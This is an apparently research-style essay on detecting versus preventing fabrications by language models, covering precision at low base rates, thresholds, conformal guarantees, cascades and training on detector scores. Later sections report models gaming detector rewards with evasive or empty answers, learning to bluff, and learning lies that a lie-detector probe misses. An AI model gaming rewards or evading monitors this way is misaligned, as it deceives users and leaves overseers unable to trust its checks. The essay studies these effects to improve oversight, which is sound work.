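Better prevention moves a chatbot down this table. When the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, the detector misses 10 fabrications instead of 50, but a person who checks every flag finds one fabrication in twelve checks instead of one in three. To keep precision at 32%, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.9%. If it stayed at 10%, some users would switch the detector off. They would then have 100 undetected fabrications and no false alarms, compared with 50 undetected fabrications and 950 false alarms before the model improved.

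Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, show how large the effect can be. They trained a detector to find claims in peer reviews that the reviewed paper doesn't support. On a test set where about half of the reviews contained a planted error, its precision was 87%. They then ran it on 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two experts had found 20 errors. The detector caught all 20 but raised 252 false alarms, so only 7% of its flags were right. Its false alarm rate had risen from about 13% to 22%, but even at 13% its precision would have been only about 12%. (People wrote these reviews, so the errors are human ones, but the arithmetic is the same.)

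Detection can still work when the base rate is low. On the same reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 errors and raised three false alarms, a precision of 85%. Twenty errors are too few to measure recall well, but three false alarms in 1,141 sound reviews is clearly a very low rate. Claude had the reviewed paper to check against, which makes the task easier than checking unsourced claims.

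Many detectors are much further from this standard. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested a detector that looks for the first token of each fabricated passage, and these first tokens made up 2.4% of all tokens. The detector's AUROC was 0.90, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.33. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a detector caught between 66% and 88% of errors, depending on the questions, when its false alarm rate was allowed to reach 30%. At a base rate of 5%, catching 66% of errors would give a precision of about 10%.

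### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed fabrication costs $100 and a false alarm costs $5 of somebody's time. If an answer has probability p of being fabricated, passing it costs 100p on average and flagging it costs 5(1 − p). Flagging is cheaper when p is above 5/105, or 4.8%. In general:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

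This rule works only if the detector's score is a calibrated probability, which it often isn't. A user can instead try several thresholds on labelled answers and compare the total costs. Suppose the detector in the example also has a strict setting, with 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate:

| Base rate and setting | Missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, sensitive | 50 | 950 | $9,750 |
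| 5%, strict | 200 | 95 | $20,475 |
| 1%, sensitive | 10 | 990 | $5,950 |
| 1%, strict | 40 | 99 | $4,495 |

The sensitive setting is better at a base rate of 5% and the strict setting is better at 1%, so an operator should reset the threshold when the model improves. Researchers can help by reporting recall at fixed false alarm rates, as *HalluGuard* (2026) does for 5% and 10%. Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a chatbot that fabricates in 1% of its answers, because at most 17% of the flags could be right.

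### Answering only some questions

A system can also withhold every answer that the detector flags, which researchers call selective answering. The user then has to weigh the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of questions answered. For GPT-5, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested cut the error rate among the model's answers from 47% to 25%, but also cut the share of questions answered from 93% to 56%.

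In the example of 10,000 answers, withholding the flagged ones lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.6%. The system also withholds about two sound answers for each fabrication it catches. At a base rate of 1%, it withholds 11 sound answers for each fabrication.

Some users will want a guarantee about the error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, provides one by setting the threshold on labelled examples. For long answers, it works like this:

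1. Collect answers to 99 questions, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim for how likely it is to be true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores at or below this cutoff.

At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claims. A new answer's own cutoff is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the chosen cutoff, so the chosen cutoff removes every false claim.

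This reasoning assumes that the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 examples. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested cases where it doesn't. After calibration on GPT-4's claims, the share of error-free answers from Qwen3-4B could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also sharply reduced the share. Calibrating on data with enough false claims restored the share, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

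Counting empty answers as error-free weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose a filter empties 80% of answers and leaves a false claim in another 10%. It satisfies the 90% guarantee, yet half of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is closer to what a reader needs.

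*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states explicitly that the guarantee is also an average over all questions. A system could therefore meet it while making errors in far more than 10% of its answers about obscure people. The guarantee can be no more reliable than the labels, which in the robustness study came from another language model, gpt-5-nano. Conformal methods therefore seem better suited to a narrow, stable task, such as answering questions about one company's documents, than to a general chatbot.

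### Whether the errors that pass are the most convincing

According to the June 2026 essay against detection, the fabrications a detector misses are the most plausible ones and therefore the most likely to fool people.

There is good evidence that detectors miss subtle errors more often than overt ones. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human labels on 50 samples of financial text. The detector missed 1% of overt errors but 47% of errors in the size of a figure and 46% of false claims that the text only implied.

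Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found a similar pattern when they varied the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini checked solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen models of different sizes, without seeing the right answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the larger models. Stronger models' mistakes are evidently harder for the same checker to catch, so prevention may lower a detector's recall as well as its precision.

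It is much less clear that the same errors fool people. The *DeepFact* experiment by Huang and colleagues allows a rough test. The PhD students were wrong about 39% of the hidden claims and the checking agent about 27%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 11% of the claims, and they were, so the agent's mistakes were of almost no use in predicting the students' mistakes. However, most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, and the figures also count true claims that the students or the agent rejected.

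The essayist's argument is probably strongest for popular misconceptions, because detectors that compare samples tend to miss them and many readers already believe them.

### Combining checks

How much a second check helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. The next table adds a second detector with the same 90% recall and 10% false alarm rate to the original example of 10,000 answers:

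| Rule for flagging | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |
| Either flags, unrelated mistakes | 495 | 5 | 1,805 | 22% |
| Both flag, unrelated mistakes | 405 | 95 | 95 | 81% |
| Either or both, identical mistakes | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |

Judge models are closer to the last row than one might hope, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge on grading, not fabrication. Both kinds erred on the same cases, and passing cases from one to the other gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that adding judges therefore helps less than it would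 if their errors were independent.

Combining detectors can make results worse. In *PARALLAX*, a combination of four detectors had a lower AUROC than the best single detector on TruthfulQA (0.70 against 0.73) and RAGTruth (0.51 against 0.57), but a higher one on HaluBench (0.96 against 0.92). *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images and found that an ensemble raised 9.4 times as many false alarms as one of its components. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the ensemble's precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for that component.

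The *DeepFact* result suggests that pairing a judge model with a human expert works better than pairing two judge models. Adding a database lookup should also help, because its mistakes come from gaps in the database and not from anything the models learned.

### What checks cost

A model can read a finished answer quickly because it processes all the tokens at once, not one at a time as it does when writing. The observer models that Rathmayr and colleagues tested needed 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per response. *PARALLAX* reports 9.6 milliseconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, but that equals its 15.6-second loading time divided by the 1,634 test prompts, so the figure probably excludes reading time. Its main probes then add between 2 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds.

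Generating ten extra samples from the same model took about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt, although a commercial server would probably be much faster. Searching the web took 7 to 29 minutes and cost 7 to 49 cents per biography in the comparison by Zhao, Liu and colleagues.

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one only on the answers that the first check flags. In the example, the first detector flags 1,400 answers. Checking only those with a web search, at 7 cents each, costs $98, compared with $700 for all 10,000. If the search has the same error rates as the first detector and its errors are independent of the first detector's, precision rises from 32% to 81%. But the search can't catch the 50 fabrications that the first detector missed, because it never checks those answers.

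Measured savings are more modest. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), token probabilities were enough to decide 57% of cases, and the cascade cost about 72% as much as running every check. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) saved up to 28% of the computation and kept 95% of the maximum gain by consulting a second model only when the first was unsure. *HalluScan* (2026) estimates that sending 40% of questions to a cheaper check would cut the cost by a factor of 1.7 but lower the AUROC from 0.688 to 0.634, losing more than a quarter of its lead over guessing.

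Rajput and colleagues are more pessimistic about cascades. On hard mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the checker reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, and the researchers conclude that the expense of replacing them cancels the savings. Most of that expense, however, was due to errors by the cheap model that answered the problems. It got 39% of them wrong, so even a perfect checker would have rejected 39% of its answers.

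Their warning about monitoring is more important. In another experiment, they repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrected versions of the answers that the checker had rejected. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% as measured by the checker, but the true rate was between 14% and 32%. The system Pesaranghader and Li describe for their bank may have the same weakness, because it re-tests corrected outputs with the same metrics that flagged them. An operator can avoid this by having people check a random sample of the answers that passed.

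### Results from working systems

Operators often publicise a detector's recall or accuracy, but neither measures how often a flag is correct. HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025) reports that more than 150 health systems use Abridge's software to draft clinical notes. One component looks for unsupported claims and another corrects them before the clinician sees the draft. According to HIT Consultant, the detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on the company's own test set of more than 10,000 clinical encounters, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

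The false alarm rate matters at least as much here, because a false alarm could make the software change a true statement in a patient's record. If 1% of claims were unsupported, even a 5% false alarm rate would mean about five false alarms for each error caught. Abridge still considers clinician review essential.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent with a filter that identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy in testing. If only 5% of replies contained a hallucination, a filter that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate.

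*HalluDetect* (2025) reports the precision and recall of detectors tested on a legal chatbot. Two general-purpose detectors, one of them LettuceDetect, caught 97% to 98% of the chatbot's hallucinations, but only 28% to 31% of their flags were right. They often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as a remark that a doctor should have prescribed the correct medicine. A detector that filters out such remarks caught 94% of hallucinations when it used GPT-4o-mini, and 54% of its flags were right. It raised 0.8 false alarms per hallucination caught, compared with 2.3 for LettuceDetect.

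## Whether detection and prevention are separate lines of research

A detector that runs before the user sees an answer does much the same job as prevention, because someone who receives a sound answer can't tell whether the model got it right or software removed a fabrication first. The choice between detection and prevention is therefore partly a false one, though how false depends on what happens when the detector flags something. The system can withhold the answer or rewrite it, perhaps after a search. A developer can also use the detector's scores to train the model, and only this makes the model itself fabricate less.

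### Withholding and rewriting answers

Withholding flagged answers is simple, but it also removes correct ones. The consistency check removed about 7 of GPT-5's correct answers for every 30 wrong ones, and the probe that Obeso and colleagues used to stop Llama from answering removed about half of its correct answers.

Rewriting can keep more of the answer. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Gemma 3 12B, an open model. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer as Gemma writes it, and another estimates whether each is fabricated. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it. The system samples 32 such responses, uses further probes to pick the best one, and inserts it into the answer before Gemma continues.

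Together with training on the probes' scores, this reduced fabrications by 58%. Out of every 100 fabrications by the original model:

- 10 disappeared because training made Gemma fabricate less.
- 35 disappeared because Gemma wrote the rest of its answer more accurately after seeing its corrections.
- 13 disappeared because Gemma corrected or retracted them.
- 42 remained.

The 35 don't belong clearly to either line of research. A detector triggered the corrections, but the corrections worked by changing the input for the rest of the answer, which is prevention. Much of this benefit also required no training, since the original Gemma achieved an overall reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections.

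The system's probes caught only 56% of the trained model's fabrications, and 85% of their flags were correct. Gemma then mishandled 42% of the fabrications the probes caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without being marked wrong for them.

*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that a model trained with a detector's help also learned to repair errors more than to avoid them. On a deliberately hard set of questions, its first drafts contained hallucinations about 90% of the time early in training and about 80% later. The share of revisions that improved the answer rose much more, from about 30% to about 60%.

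### Training on a detector's scores

Reinforcement learning can use a detector in place of a human grader. The training software samples several of the model's answers to a question, scores each one with the detector, and adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first two.

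Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B at Meta with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks them with Google Search. They first had to cut its running time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. Across six sets of questions, the share of claims that VeriScore judged supported rose from 45% to 68%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29. No human checked these results, which matters because VeriScore did only modestly better than guessing in the later tests by Wang and colleagues.

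*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. A judge model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The answer earns 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" also earns 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with a judge model's rating of general helpfulness in the last column.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Helpfulness |
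|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Using the quality rating as the reward slightly increased fabrication in long answers, so it matters that the reward measures truth and not general quality. With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography shrank from 30 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100 questions, while right answers fell only from about 20 to 18. When the researchers told the model to guess, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

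This is a much better tradeoff than withholding answers produced with GPT-5 or Llama, though the models and questions differ. It suggests that a detector may be more useful in training than as a filter.

### How models exploit a detector

A model can also raise its score without becoming more useful. Early in their work, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their comparison of rewards shows the same problem more systematically. The last column gives how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

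| Reward | Supported claims, % | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers. Adding a judge's assessment of relevance fixed most of the problem with little loss of accuracy.

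The all-or-nothing reward was harder to exploit, but the model could still exploit it. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its original probabilities. When they made this penalty too weak, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything.

Their reward has another gap, because an invented detail that no retrieved page contradicts earns full marks. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when such gaps teach a model to bluff. In one of their experiments, a model judges whether a program is correct. It earns b for answering "correct", which tests can't confirm, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p when it tries, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns p × r on average. A bluff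 always earns b. Honesty should therefore survive if:

p × r / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and equal rewards, the ratio is 0.7 and bluffing earns more. Raising r to 1.5 times b brings the ratio to 1.05. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings with small models, and no run that started above 1 ended in constant bluffing. Setting the reward for the honest answer too high caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

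The quality of the detector also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one agreed on 92%. With the weaker grader, the model's reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger grader, the two scores rose together. The experiment measured general quality rather than fabrication, but it suggests that better detection research would also improve prevention.

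### Whether training spoils the monitor

A developer who trains a model against a detector may also lose the detector as a monitor, if the model learns to write falsehoods that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe that detects lies. Their simulated graders gave 2 points for a lie the probe missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie the probe caught.

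If the probe missed lies at random, with recall t, a lie would earn 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever recall is above one third. But a model that discovers a kind of lie the probe always misses can earn 2 points every time. The danger therefore depends on the probe's average recall, which lies it misses, and how freely the model explores.

The results fit this account. In the worst cases, the trained models deceived users more than 85% of the time. Higher recall or a stronger KL penalty led to honest models, as did a training method that learns from a fixed set of answers and explores less. That method kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall. The models' lies contradicted facts in the prompt, and the graders favoured undetected lies by design, so the percentages don't apply to fabrications that come from ignorance.

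In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on larger models. With the probe set to 99% recall, undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. False alarms were the main obstacle. A probe trained on other models' answers could flag more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

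Prasad and colleagues protected their probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore improve its score only by changing its words, not by rearranging its own hidden states. This seems to have worked, since after about 360 training steps the reward probes were as good at choosing corrections as before, even when they read the trained model's own hidden states. Gemma also made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

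High accuracy before training doesn't guarantee this outcome. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a probe recognised correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. The models were very small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

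Training can also make a monitor's threshold unreliable, even when the monitor isn't used in the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to a model that judged whether statements followed from a set of rules, then trained the model with rewards that taught it to bluff. The probe still separated statements that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow. Developers should therefore reset a monitor's threshold on newly labelled answers after each round of training, and keep at least one detector out of the reward to check the result.

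### What each line of research receives

A funder should care more about what the next dollar would achieve in each line than about which line matters more overall. The effect of that dollar depends partly on how much each line already receives, but there seems to be no published count of papers or funding that separates the two.

Surveys give only a rough indication of whether detection and prevention are separate lines of research. Alansari and Luqman compare eleven earlier surveys and credit four with a new classification of detection methods and at least six with a new classification of mitigation methods. *Hallucinations in LLMs* compares ten earlier surveys and lists nine as covering mitigation, three as covering prevention and none as covering detection. The two comparisons disagree about a survey by Ye and colleagues, which Alansari and Luqman credit with classifying detection methods,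 and neither comparison is a good measure of research effort.

A more careful count would also have to handle studies that fall under both lines of research. *Hallucinations in LLMs* sensibly allows one study to count as both detection and prevention. By that rule, the experiments by Prasad and colleagues would belong to both.

### Who can act

Only the developer can retrain a closed model, although universities and small companies can do prevention research on open ones. The cost is now modest in some cases. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that doing the same with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000. Courts and journals, however, receive text from many models, often without knowing which, and can only check it.

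A detector's benefit also depends on who runs it. Suppose 10% of a model's users run a detector that catches 56% of fabrications, as the Goodfire probes did, and act on every flag. This stops 5.6% of all fabrications. Training the model to fabricate 10% less helps every user, so the detector stops more fabrications only if over 18% of users run it. If the developer runs it for everyone, it stops 56%. The same research can therefore stop ten times as many fabrications when a developer adopts it.

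### Research that serves both

Labelled falsehoods are useful for both detection and prevention. The theorems of Karbasi and colleagues suggest that detectors need them, and so a developer who wants to use a detector as a reward needs them too. Pang and colleagues reused their volunteers' judgements of picture descriptions for prevention. They computed the mean shift between a model's hidden states for correct and fabricated descriptions, and removed that direction from the hidden states while the model ran. For the errors that people noticed easily, this cut a 3-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate by 32%. However, the model was judging descriptions rather than writing them, so the effect on its own fabrications may differ.

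Detection research can use generated fabrications too. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains one model to write fabrications that are hard for a detector to catch, and trains the detector on them. The model writing the fabrications exploited its reward by giving trivial answers or refusing to answer, until the researchers added a penalty.

Tests that penalise wrong answers also help both detection and prevention. They reward models for abstaining instead of guessing wrongly, and they show whether a detector removes enough wrong answers to justify the right ones it also removes. Other work helps mainly one or the other. A court needs a complete index of cases to check citations, but that index does little to stop a model from inventing a birthday. Developers can also change how they score their models without a new detector.

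The best remaining reason to put detection first is that both lines of research need more accurate checkers. Such a checker can filter answers now and later provide a better reward for training, and it also works on text from models nobody can retrain. This reason applies to courts, journals and users of closed models, who have few other options. It also applies to an independent funder, provided the research goes into checkers that find a model's own mistakes and still work after training. Developers already have commercial reasons to reduce fabrication, but less reason to build tools that expose errors in anyone's model.

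The best remaining reason to put prevention first is that it also protects people who would never run a detector. This reason applies most clearly to developers, who can change the model for every user at once. If developers already have adequate detectors and lack only the incentive to use them, it can also apply to a funder who can influence them, for instance by paying for tests that penalise guessing.
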